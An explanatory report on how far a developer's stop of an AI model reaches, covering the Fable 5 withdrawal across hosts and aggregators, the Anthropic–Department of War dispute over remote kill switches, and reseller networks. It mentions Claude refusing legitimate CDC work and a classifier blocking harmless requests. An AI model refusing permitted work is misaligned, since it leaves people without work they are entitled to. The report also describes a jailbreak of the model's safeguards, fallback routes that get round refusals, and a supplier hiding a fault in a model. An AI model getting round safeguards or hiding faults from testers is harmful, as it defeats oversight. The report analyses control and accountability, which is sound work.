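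Netlify told customers that requests for Fable 5 would fail until access came back. Netlify's *Claude Fable 5 now available in AI Gateway* (2026) includes a sample program, published four days earlier, with the model's name written into the code. Anyone who had copied that sample had a broken feature until someone changed the name or added a fallback model.

Netlify's status notice appeared at 4:25am ET on Saturday, more than six hours after Willison's first error message. Netlify marked the incident as resolved on Monday morning, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), while Fable 5 was still off everywhere. Presumably Netlify meant it had nothing left to fix, but a customer using software that checks for the word "resolved" could have concluded that the model was back more than two weeks too early.

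GitLab, which sells tools for programmers, had to change its own software. Its chat assistant lets users choose a model, and Fable 5 was still on the menu after the withdrawal, so anyone who picked it got an error. According to *Duo* (2026), GitLab's record of the incident, the failed requests kept error rates high in the service behind the assistant and set off alerts. GitLab released a fix that removed Fable 5 from the assistant and from the company's internal gateway. The errors then fell, but users still had to pick another model by hand.

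Anthropic could stop the model without GitLab's help, but GitLab needed the fix so that its own product would stop offering the withdrawn model. The software firm in the insurer's case would have been in the same position if its claims agent had run on Fable 5. The agent would already have lost its model, and the firm would still have had to fix the agent on a Friday night.

Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, disabled Fable 5 in its personal assistant, but agents that customers had set up with Fable 5 kept working by switching to Opus 4.8, according to Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026).

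The table lists the layers in order, as far as the published times allow. Most of these times come from notices, and only Willison's is the time of a failed request.

| Layer | First published sign of the stop (ET) | What users met |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | Notice at 8:50pm, 12 June; first error in Willison's test at 9:59pm | An error recommending Opus 4.8 |
| Amazon Bedrock | Notice at 9:26pm, 12 June | A status notice; other models still worked |
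| Google Cloud | No time published | No entry in the release notes |
| Microsoft Foundry | No time published | No notice on the launch post |
| GitHub Copilot | 12 June, no time given | A notice naming other Claude models |
| Notion | 11:04pm, 12 June, if its status page uses UTC | A notice; customers' own agents moved to Opus 4.8 |
| Netlify | 4:25am, 13 June | Failed requests |
| GitLab | 13 June, no time given | An error, then a menu without Fable 5 |
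| Vercel | No time given | A notice; other Anthropic models still worked |

Some people moved to another developer. At the media company Every, a manager and an engineer switched to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, while another manager went back to Opus 4.8.

### Nobody refused

The withdrawal is good evidence of how far a stop can reach, but it tells us little about what happens when a host objects, because no host is known to have resisted. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it. AWS acted at Anthropic's request, in support of an order that was by then known across the industry. All three hosts are American companies, and any that kept selling Fable 5 to foreigners would have taken a serious legal risk for one model.

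A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw on its own would have no such order to support its request, so it would have to rely on its contract with the host and on the host's good sense. The June case doesn't show whether AWS would have acted as quickly without an order or would first have asked Anthropic for evidence.

The day before the shutdown shows more about what happens when the parties disagree. Amazon had told officials that it could get around Fable's safeguards, and the officials wanted the model fixed or withdrawn. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow. While they argued, Fable 5 stayed on sale, including on Bedrock, where AWS could have switched it off without asking anyone. All three parties could have stopped the model voluntarily or pressed others to, but it kept running until the government issued a legal order.

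### Why did Amazon go to the government?

Amazon hasn't explained why it took its findings to Washington and left the model on Bedrock. A spokesperson told Fortune that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks", and that Amazon doesn't share the details of such discussions.

Going by that statement, officials may have approached Amazon first. Nolan noted that an unnamed source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model, but it remains unclear whether Amazon ran its tests at the government's request or on its own initiative. If Amazon acted on its own initiative, Jassy chose to report a business partner to the government rather than simply responding to a request.

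Amazon also wasn't the only company to call. At least five others contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios.

The government blames Anthropic. Sacks wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had reported the jailbreak, and that the administration issued the order reluctantly after Amodei refused to act. Senior officials told Politico that export controls were a last resort. Before using them, the administration had asked security experts to check Amazon's findings, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*.

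Anthropic says the government overreacted. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told officials about the planned release several times and that they hadn't objected. The source who described the 90-minute deadline also said that nobody had previously told Anthropic of a national security threat. On the evening of the order, Anthropic wrote that it had seen only a few minor software flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak.

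Later tests mostly support Anthropic's view of how serious the findings were, but Anthropic itself reported those tests. In Amazon's tests, Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also found that every model it tried could write the same exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. According to iClarified (2026), Andrew Morris, founder of the security company GreyNoise Intelligence, also thought the findings fell well short of what would normally cause alarm.

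Still, Amazon and the officials had to judge the risk before those tests. They knew that someone had got past the safeguards within days of launch, and they couldn't rule out that a better attacker would get further. The news site Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had used the same jailbreak, though it was unclear what evidence the suspicion rested on. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had never raised this with the company.

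None of this explains why AWS left Fable 5 on Bedrock, but one plausible reason is that removing it would not have made anyone much safer. The problem was in the model's safeguards, so an attacker who lost access on Bedrock could have tried the same prompts on Anthropic's API, Google Cloud or Foundry. Anthropic or the government could have stopped access on all of these platforms. Removing the model would also have sent AWS's paying customers to Google and Microsoft. And AWS may have been unsure whether it had the legal right to remove the model, since its terms with customers don't clearly cover a dangerous model that everyone is using properly.

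It seems unlikely that Amazon mainly wanted to hurt a competitor, though it sells models of its own. Amazon owns a large stake in Anthropic and earns money from Claude on Bedrock, so it stood to lose from the shutdown too.

The practical explanation is incomplete, because Amazon could also have asked Anthropic to fix the safeguards. Only Anthropic could retrain them, and it eventually did. The published accounts don't show whether Amazon approached Anthropic before Jassy spoke to officials. Going to the government looks reasonable if Anthropic had already dismissed the report, but if Amazon hadn't approached Anthropic, it bypassed the only company that could have repaired the model while keeping it in service.

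### Nineteen days later

The government let the models back in stages. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, which included more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic hadn't been able to sort its users by nationality on the night of the order, but it could switch a model on for organisations that the government had approved by name. This was manageable for Mythos 5 because it had few customers, but it would have been far harder for Fable 5.

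The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic had also begun working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks.

Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return to the company's own services on 1 July, and to AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry "as quickly as possible". This suggests that customers of those platforms had to wait longer. Info-Tech's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) described AWS that week as still working to get the model back onto Bedrock, and DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the three platforms as following "soon after" Anthropic.

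But at least one route on Bedrock was working by 2:50am ET on 1 July, when a writer at Classmethod got an answer from Fable 5 there. Anthropic restored its own services at "3:30 ET", according to Every, which doesn't specify morning or afternoon. Either way, Bedrock may have been ahead of Anthropic's own services, at least for some customers.

After the return to Bedrock, Fable 5 didn't work at every address Classmethod tried. The successful request went through an address that spreads traffic over three US regions. Three attempts through the global address failed with an unexplained server error. Bedrock's newer endpoint returned a model-not-found error in all five regions tested, but Classmethod hadn't tested it before the shutdown, so it may never have offered Fable 5. Even so, a customer could easily have read that the model was back and still got an error.

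GitHub announced on 1 July that it had re-enabled Fable 5 in Copilot, and Notion closed its incident the same day. Google's restoration of the model is as hard to date as its withdrawal. Google Cloud's release notes don't mention Fable again until 1 September, when version 5.1 arrived.

Some websites reported a much earlier return. Tech Jacks Solutions wrote that the models had been offline only six days and were back on all three hosts, with new identity checks. It noted on the same page that the link to its source was broken and that the platform details were unconfirmed. Octagon AI's *When will Anthropic restore Fable 5 access for US customers?*, a commentary on a prediction market, also dated the return to 18 June.

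Both were almost certainly wrong. According to Anthropic, the controls stayed in force until 30 June, and Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) described the access dispute as unresolved that same day. The market's own prices also suggest there was no earlier return. On 23 June, five days after the supposed return, traders put the chance of one before 17 July at only 74%.

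Customers didn't get back quite the same service they had lost. The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, and Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Info-Tech advised companies to test Fable 5 again before relying on it, but some may have resumed using it without deciding to. Classmethod's request on 1 July worked with the agreement and data settings that its writer had set up in June, so a program that had been retrying since the shutdown could have started working again on the changed service without anyone noticing.

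## Can a developer stop a model inside a government's closed network?

AWS withdrew Fable 5 from Bedrock the same evening Anthropic asked it to. On a classified military network, however, the customer controls who has access and may strongly want the model to keep running. The best public evidence of what a developer can do there comes from Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The department feared that Anthropic would switch Claude off during a military operation. Anthropic replied under oath that it had no way to do so.

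### How the dispute began

Claude has run on US classified networks since June 2024, according to Anthropic. *Anthropic vs DoW 6 the court rules* describes how Anthropic staff with security clearances fine-tuned a Claude Sonnet model for that environment. Since March 2025, the department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms.

Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks a target without a human decision. In autumn 2025, the department asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept, and Amodei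 publicly refused on the 26th.

Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" on 3 March, which let the department exclude Claude from its systems. He relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court: a federal trial court in San Francisco and the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. Both cases raised the question of whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivering it.

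### What Anthropic says it can't do

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, gave the first sworn answer in March, writing that "Anthropic does not maintain any back door or remote 'kill switch'" (*Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war*, 2026). He added that Anthropic's staff couldn't log in to the department's systems to alter or disable a running model.

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, summarised a later, more detailed declaration by Ramasamy in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic hands a finished model to the department or one of its main contractors. The cloud provider and the department then test the model's security and evaluate its answers to prompts that imitate real work. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, though it responds to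 feedback. Once the department has approved and deployed the model, Anthropic can't change it, shut it down or read the prompts.

To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model and deliver it, and the cloud provider and the department test that model before it replaces the old one. Anthropic therefore can't patch the model overnight, as a software company might patch a program.

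Anthropic repeated in its opening brief to the D.C. Circuit on 22 April that it had no visibility into a deployed model and no technical means of controlling it, according to Axios' *Anthropic*. Miller and Swift (2026), in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*, reported the same denial. The 96-page filing was meant to answer questions from the judges, according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday. Two weeks earlier, the court's order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) had told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivery.

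Anthropic has considerable influence before delivery but little afterwards. The table, based on Lin's summary, compares Anthropic's usual controls with what remains of them in Claude Gov.

| Control | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic shapes the model's behaviour before release | Anthropic shapes it before delivery, and it stays fixed until a new model replaces it |
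| Live safeguards | Detect harmful use and can sometimes intervene | Record a risk score for prompts but can't intervene; Anthropic can't see the scores |
| Usage policy | Anthropic's standard restrictions | Fewer restrictions, which Anthropic can't enforce technically |

If the department used Claude Gov for something the policy prohibited, Anthropic would probably find out only if someone told it. It could then complain or go to court, but it couldn't block further prompts.

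### What the government feared

Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, also wrote the department's risk assessment. In a four-page memo dated 2 March, he warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the department would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also thought the model might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, though a delivered model doesn't change by itself.

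Michael doubted whether Anthropic would let its software keep working, partly because, he said, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive mission abroad. Media reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the mission as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Before Hegseth acted, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic didn't object to that use, and Michael didn't identify anything the company had done to stop it.

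Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two prohibitions. The call was a condition of the contract, and the model would have kept running without it. A commander could still reasonably object to having to make that call during an attack.

The government's argument changed during the San Francisco case. On 17 March, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His second declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers eventually told Lin that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They now feared "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would secretly train its own views into the next version. The older argument lasted longer in Washington.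 In May, Courthouse News reported that the judges there seemed critical of the government's claims about a "remote kill switch".

The narrower argument is harder to dismiss because the department can't train a new Claude itself. It depends on Anthropic for each improvement, and Anthropic decides what the next version will refuse to do. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that everyone "forget about the concern about the kill switch in real time" and consider how unpredictable the model was, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said there was a real prospect of "new red lines". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the department on similar grounds, arguing that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses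 of something the military relies on.

Anthropic could refuse to supply the next model, but the current one would keep working, and the department would have time to find another supplier. It could also supply a new model with a hidden fault. Testers would probably notice a model that refused ordinary military tasks, but they can try only a sample of prompts and might miss a fault that appeared in rare circumstances. But any AI supplier could attempt this, and the department had little evidence that Anthropic would. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which suggests he did not expect sabotage.

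### What the judges found

Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions against Anthropic on 26 March and ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" access to a model deployed in a national security system. She also noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

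Lin's finding is good evidence, though it rests mainly on the account of Ramasamy, an Anthropic employee, rather than an independent inspection. She accepted that account because the government had offered nothing to contradict it. The department and its contractors run these systems and tested the models themselves, so they were well placed to expose a false claim and had strong reason to.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite legal conclusion on 25 September, when it upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote the majority opinion. In April, the court had refused to suspend the designation, partly because the department relied on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude.

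The majority didn't find that Anthropic had a kill switch. It answered the company's denial by pointing out that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". It also noted that built-in restrictions had stopped the model from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion".

Those restrictions are very different from a remote stop. In one such case in 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. The restrictions blocked legitimate work, but they were already in the model when the agency began using it, and nobody at Anthropic had chosen to interrupt the agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

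The two courts reached different results largely because they applied different laws. The law in Lin's case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the one before the D.C. Circuit covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use. The majority held that the second law requires no bad motive and took "manipulate" to mean roughly to arrange or control skilfully, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique by a technology trade association. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the courts disagreed about Hegseth's motive. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, while the majority attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of the contract term, in a passage quoted in Reason's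 *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" meant deliberate, deceptive subversion, and that the law didn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked.

The majority's reading could discourage developers from building a remote emergency stop at all. If motive doesn't matter, even a stop meant only for dangerous faults would let the developer deny the department its model, so a company that wants military contracts would be safer without one.

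On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. A rehearing could change what counts as a supply chain risk but is unlikely to change anyone's view of how Claude Gov works, since the government no longer disputes the main facts.

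### OpenAI's arrangement with the same department

OpenAI agreed to supply the department after the talks with Anthropic collapsed. It said its models would run only in the cloud, which would let it keep control of its safeguards. In principle, a developer can put a filter in front of a model in a data centre and update the filter as it learns about new dangers. The developer would have much less control over a copy installed on a drone.

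But running a model in the cloud doesn't by itself give the developer control. Cloud providers helped deploy Claude Gov too, and Anthropic still couldn't reach it. OpenAI's control depends on whether its staff or software can change the filter after it enters the classified network. If they can, OpenAI could make the model useless, though still running, by tightening the filter until it blocked every request. Otherwise, the filter is like Claude's training, which the developer chooses in advance and can't adjust in an emergency.

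If OpenAI does have full control of its safeguards, the department let it have much the same power that it said it feared Anthropic having. The department may trust OpenAI not to use that power. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. That would be difficult to reconcile with OpenAI having full control of its safeguards, unless OpenAI has agreed not to use them against lawful work.

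Amodei thought OpenAI was overstating its protections. In a leaked memo to staff, he called the "safety layer" OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the department "safety theater". He was hardly neutral, since the Pentagon had said hours earlier that it would cut ties with Anthropic, his company. Still, his doubt is consistent with what Anthropic told the courts about how little a developer can control once its model is on a classified system. OpenAI's claim hasn't been tested in a lawsuit where the government had a reason to contradict it.

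### What the customer gains and the developer loses

A military customer has good reasons to want this isolation. The customer can be confident that the model will keep working if it falls out with the developer, the developer goes bankrupt, or a hacker takes over the developer's systems. But the isolation also blocks the developer's command to stop the model when stopping it would be useful.

Suppose Anthropic discovers that Claude Gov sometimes mistakes a type of farm vehicle for a missile launcher. The company would have to warn the department or the contractor and hope the warning reached the people using the model. It couldn't check whether anyone was using Claude to examine images, or whether they had stopped. A corrected model would have to pass the department's tests before it could replace the faulty one.

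Either the department or the company that runs the servers could stop the model. That company is in the same position as AWS on commercial Bedrock, except that its customer is the military. It would presumably hesitate to shut down a system in the middle of an operation because of a developer's warning, so in practice the department would probably decide. The department also has to watch for problems itself, because Claude Gov's risk scores are useful only if someone on the government's side reads them and acts.

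### How the government stopped using Claude

On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Several agencies quickly cut off access themselves, without needing a kill switch at Anthropic. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, told them that its USAi service would suspend all Anthropic models immediately. The government's personnel office announced that it had blocked access to Claude. Within a week, Claude was no longer available on the Treasury's systems.

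The Pentagon moved much more slowly. Its chief information officer gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said Anthropic would continue to provide its services for up to six months. He had earlier threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that can force companies to supply the government, to get Claude without the restrictions. Amodei had offered to help the department move to another supplier. The department had the authority to turn Claude off at once, but it evidently needed time to replace it. A customer that depends heavily on a model may find it too disruptive to shut the model off suddenly, even in an emergency.

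Hegseth's first announcement could also have affected people with no connection to the military. He barred the US military's contractors, suppliers and partners from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, so following his words literally would have meant withdrawing Claude from every customer, including the insurer with its motor claims. One customer would then have stopped a model for everybody else, even though nobody had found a fault in it.

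The government later conceded to Lin that no law authorised such a broad ban. Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the formal designation covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. The D.C. Circuit described the ban similarly in its April order, noting that contractors could still use Claude in their work for other clients. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all kept offering Claude for non-defence work.

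## Does a stop reach aggregators and resellers?

An aggregator can often get the same model from several companies, so when one of them stops serving it, customers' requests may go to another. Military users of Claude Gov, by contrast, depend on the copy inside their own network.

### How an aggregator picks a route

The aggregator OpenRouter lists the companies that serve each model. For a Claude model, these can include Anthropic, AWS and Google.

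OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* explains how it chooses between the companies that serve a model. Companies that have had a significant outage in the last 30 seconds go to the back of the queue. Among the rest, OpenRouter favours cheaper ones by weighting each company by 1/p², where p is its price, so a company that charges $1 per million tokens is nine times as likely to get a request as one that charges $3. If Anthropic, AWS and Google all charged the same for a model, each would get about a third of the requests, and the other two would serve as backups.

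If the chosen host is down or has hit a rate limit, OpenRouter tries the next one by default. The router reacts to the error regardless of its cause, so a host's deliberate stop can look the same as a breakdown. OpenRouter switches to a different model only if the customer has listed one, but it recommends listing one on the first day. Its sample program falls back from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini.

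Customers can also give the aggregator the keys to their own accounts with developers and hosts. OpenRouter's *Bring your own API Keys* gives the example of a customer that has accounts with AWS and Google but asks for Anthropic first. OpenRouter then has five routes to the model, and it tries its own Anthropic account first, then the customer's AWS and Google accounts, and finally its own AWS and Google accounts.

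If AWS suspends that customer, four routes remain, and one of them leads back to AWS through OpenRouter's account. Under the default settings, the customer might therefore still be able to reach AWS despite the suspension. The customer can prevent this by choosing the strictest setting, under which a request fails unless one of the customer's own chosen keys can serve it.

Some companies run the gateway themselves. LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support* describes software that reaches Claude Fable 5 through Anthropic, Azure, Google and Bedrock with the company's own credentials. The company can also set the software to switch to another model after several failed attempts, according to LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)*. No outside aggregator is involved, so a developer that wants to stop these requests has to deal with the company itself or with each host.

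### The insurer's agent under three stops

Suppose again that the insurer's claims agent runs on the Claude model that is bad at checking repair estimates. The aggregator works like OpenRouter and normally uses Bedrock.

If AWS withdraws the model and nobody else acts, the next claim fails on Bedrock and the aggregator sends it to Google or Anthropic, where the agent gets the same model with the same fault. The stop works only if the software firm has set the aggregator to use only Bedrock. OpenRouter warns customers that such limits leave fewer ways to recover from an outage, but allowing other hosts makes the agent harder to stop.

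If the developer gets the model withdrawn everywhere, the aggregator has nowhere to send the request. This happened in June, when Vercel and Netlify had to tell their customers that Fable 5 was no longer available. AI Pulse's *Claude Fable 5 Status* tested the model every five minutes through both Anthropic's API and OpenRouter, and also listed it as offline. The insurer's agent would get an error and stop, unless the software firm had listed a second model as a fallback.

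If only the aggregator drops Claude, all its customers lose access through it, whichever host they were using. Everyone else can still use Claude. The software firm could regain access by opening an account with AWS or another aggregator and changing the address in its program.

An aggregator can also go down completely. In August 2025, a database failure stopped OpenRouter's routing for about 50 minutes. A list of backup models doesn't help during such an outage, because the aggregator must be working to switch to them.

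| Who stops the model | Routes left through the aggregator | Agent with no second model listed | Agent with a second model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, on Bedrock only | Google and Anthropic | Continues with the faulty model | Continues with the faulty model |
| The developer, everywhere | None | Stops | Continues with the other model |
| The aggregator only | None | Stops until the firm finds another route | Continues with the other model |

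Fallback can also undo the smallest kind of stop, a developer's refusal of a single request. When Fable 5 returned with a stricter classifier, *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* (Zheng, 2026) told Vercel's customers to list other models for the gateway to try in order if Anthropic refused. The sample list contained two other Claude models, so Anthropic's safeguards would still apply. But customers write their own lists, and OpenRouter's guide suggests an "unfiltered model" as the backup when a filtered one refuses.

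### Windsurf loses its direct supply

In June 2025, Anthropic withdrew nearly all the Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet capacity it sold directly to Windsurf, whose coding tool lets users choose between models. Other routes stayed open. The withdrawal came days after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which gives Windsurf's side of the dispute.

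Windsurf still had some capacity from other companies that ran the models, but not enough for all its users, so it removed the models from its free plan and trials and warned everyone else of possible shortages. Users could also connect their own Anthropic keys, which made them Anthropic's customers. To cut them off by account suspension, Anthropic would have had to suspend each one separately.

Anthropic had a commercial reason for cutting Windsurf's access. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned a shortage of computing power. Neither reason required Anthropic to close every route to Claude, as a dangerous fault might have, and it isn't known whether Anthropic asked the other suppliers to stop serving Windsurf.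 By 16 July, Windsurf's paying users had direct access to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.

A stop that leaves other routes open can still hurt customers if those routes lack the capacity for the extra traffic. Windsurf's free users lost the models because the remaining suppliers couldn't serve everyone. The spare capacity would probably be enough for an insurer with a few hundred claims a day.

### LLM Gateway closes both its routes

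In July 2026, the aggregator LLM Gateway suspended Fable 5 on its Anthropic and Bedrock routes at the same time. LLM Gateway told customers in *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended* that it was working through a "usage-policy matter" with Anthropic. Requests for the model returned a clear error, and the router stopped using Fable 5 as a fallback for other models.

Anthropic could have closed LLM Gateway's direct account on its own, but it would have needed AWS to close the Bedrock route. LLM Gateway closed both routes itself. It didn't say what the policy problem was or whether Anthropic had asked for the suspension. It said it preferred a clean pause to "intermittent failures", so it may have expected one of the routes to stop working anyway.

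The notice could still have misled some customers. The suspension was temporary, but the error used code 410, which normally means that a web resource is permanently gone. A program that relied on that meaning might have dropped the model for good. One of the suggested replacements was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had retired from its own API in February, so LLM Gateway could presumably supply it only through a host that still ran it.

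The dispute doesn't seem to have done lasting damage, since LLM Gateway later offered the next version of the model, according to LLM Gateway's *Claude Fable 5.1*.

### What aggregators' terms allow

Customers of an aggregator must follow the developers' rules as well as the aggregator's. Under OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026), a customer must comply with the terms for each model it uses and make sure its own customers do too. Vercel's *AI Product Terms* make the developers' terms part of Vercel's contract and extend them to anyone who uses the customer's application. If the insurer's software firm used either company, the firm would be responsible for the insurer's compliance with rules the insurer may never have read.

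OpenRouter can suspend a customer's access to a model if the "Model Provider" requires or requests it, even if nobody has broken a rule. This power is useful when a model is dangerous but its users have done nothing wrong, which Anthropic's own suspension clause doesn't clearly cover. OpenRouter promises reasonable efforts to give advance notice but doesn't guarantee it.

Large customers have a different contract, OpenRouter's *Enterprise Access Agreement* (2026), which links suspension to a breach by the customer. OpenRouter may detect the breach itself or hear about it from the provider. A request to stop a faulty model would fit that clause less well. However, like Anthropic, OpenRouter supplies models only "as-available", so removing one probably wouldn't breach the agreement.

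Both OpenRouter contracts state that each provider "retains sole control" over access to its model. For Claude on Bedrock, that describes AWS better than Anthropic, which cannot cut off access there. OpenRouter's routing documentation does use "provider" for hosts. The ambiguity about who the provider is could matter to a suspended customer, because OpenRouter leaves the customer to resolve the problem with the provider. The insurer's software firm may have no account with either Anthropic or AWS.

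Vercel can suspend access to prevent a security risk, or a risk of harm or liability to itself or "any third party", which would include drivers who lose money because of a faulty claims agent. A customer that has only breached the terms gets 30 days to fix the breach after a notice. Vercel can also suspend anyone for any other reason without notice, but then it has to refund unused prepaid fees.

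Like the hosts' clauses, these permit a stop but don't require one. An aggregator that refused a developer's request could still lose access to the model, since the developer can suspend the aggregator's direct account and ask the hosts to suspend its accounts with them.

### Who is behind the request?

A developer that can tell an aggregator's users apart doesn't have to suspend the aggregator's whole account. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* describes an optional label that customers can attach to each request to show which of their users sent it. When a provider requires a user identity, OpenRouter sends it a scrambled code made from the label. The provider can then block that code without learning the person's name.

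Requests without a label all share the customer account's identity, so blocking one user can affect everyone who uses the product. In the insurer's case, the software firm could give each client its own label. A provider that used these labels could then block the insurer without blocking the firm's other clients.

The labels depend on the software firm's cooperation, and a firm that is itself misusing the model has little reason to label its traffic honestly. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends a similar system for the company's own API but doesn't require it. OpenRouter's customers can also keep a register of their users, but marking a user as inactive there doesn't block that user's requests.

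Location data is unreliable too. OpenRouter tries to tell providers which country a request came from, but it warns in its terms that this information isn't always accurate. A developer that had to block a single country could therefore miss some requests from there that come through an aggregator.

### Resale without permission

OpenRouter's standard terms forbid customers from reselling API access to models. Some resellers ignore such bans, and they are much harder to stop than a company that publishes its terms and responds to emails.

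In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it says the companies reached it through fraudulent accounts and unauthorised resellers. It counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, an average of around 700 per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed.

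The resellers spread their accounts across Anthropic's API and the cloud platforms, so a single company sees only part of the network. When an account is banned, the reseller replaces it. One network had more than 20,000 accounts running at once and mixed the AI companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. Suspending accounts achieves little against a network of that size, and each suspension may interrupt someone who doesn't know where their access comes from.

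Withdrawing a model everywhere would work better, because these resellers don't have the weights and every genuine answer they sell comes from Anthropic or a host. But it would also cut off all the honest customers, and the resellers might move to another model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

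Anthropic has instead tightened its checks on the types of account that fraudsters use most. It also shares technical signs of these networks with cloud companies and other AI developers. This should help a host recognise accounts that Anthropic has already caught on its own API, but Anthropic hasn't published how many accounts hosts have closed as a result.

Other resellers use stolen access. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that it accused of stealing customers' keys to OpenAI's models on Azure and selling the access to others. Microsoft could revoke the stolen keys, but doing so also interrupts service for the customers they belong to, at least until those customers have new ones. A judge allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group used. A seizure can shut down the reseller's sales, which a host can't do by revoking keys one at a time.

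### Models sold under the wrong name

A customer of an unofficial reseller may not be getting the model it pays for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that sell access to well-known models in places where the developers don't offer them, and that don't disclose where their answers come from. It found 17 such services, which scientists had used in 187 academic papers. Four had shut down by the time the paper was finished, and fifteen were run by individuals with no clear public identity, so a developer with an urgent warning would often have nobody to send it to.

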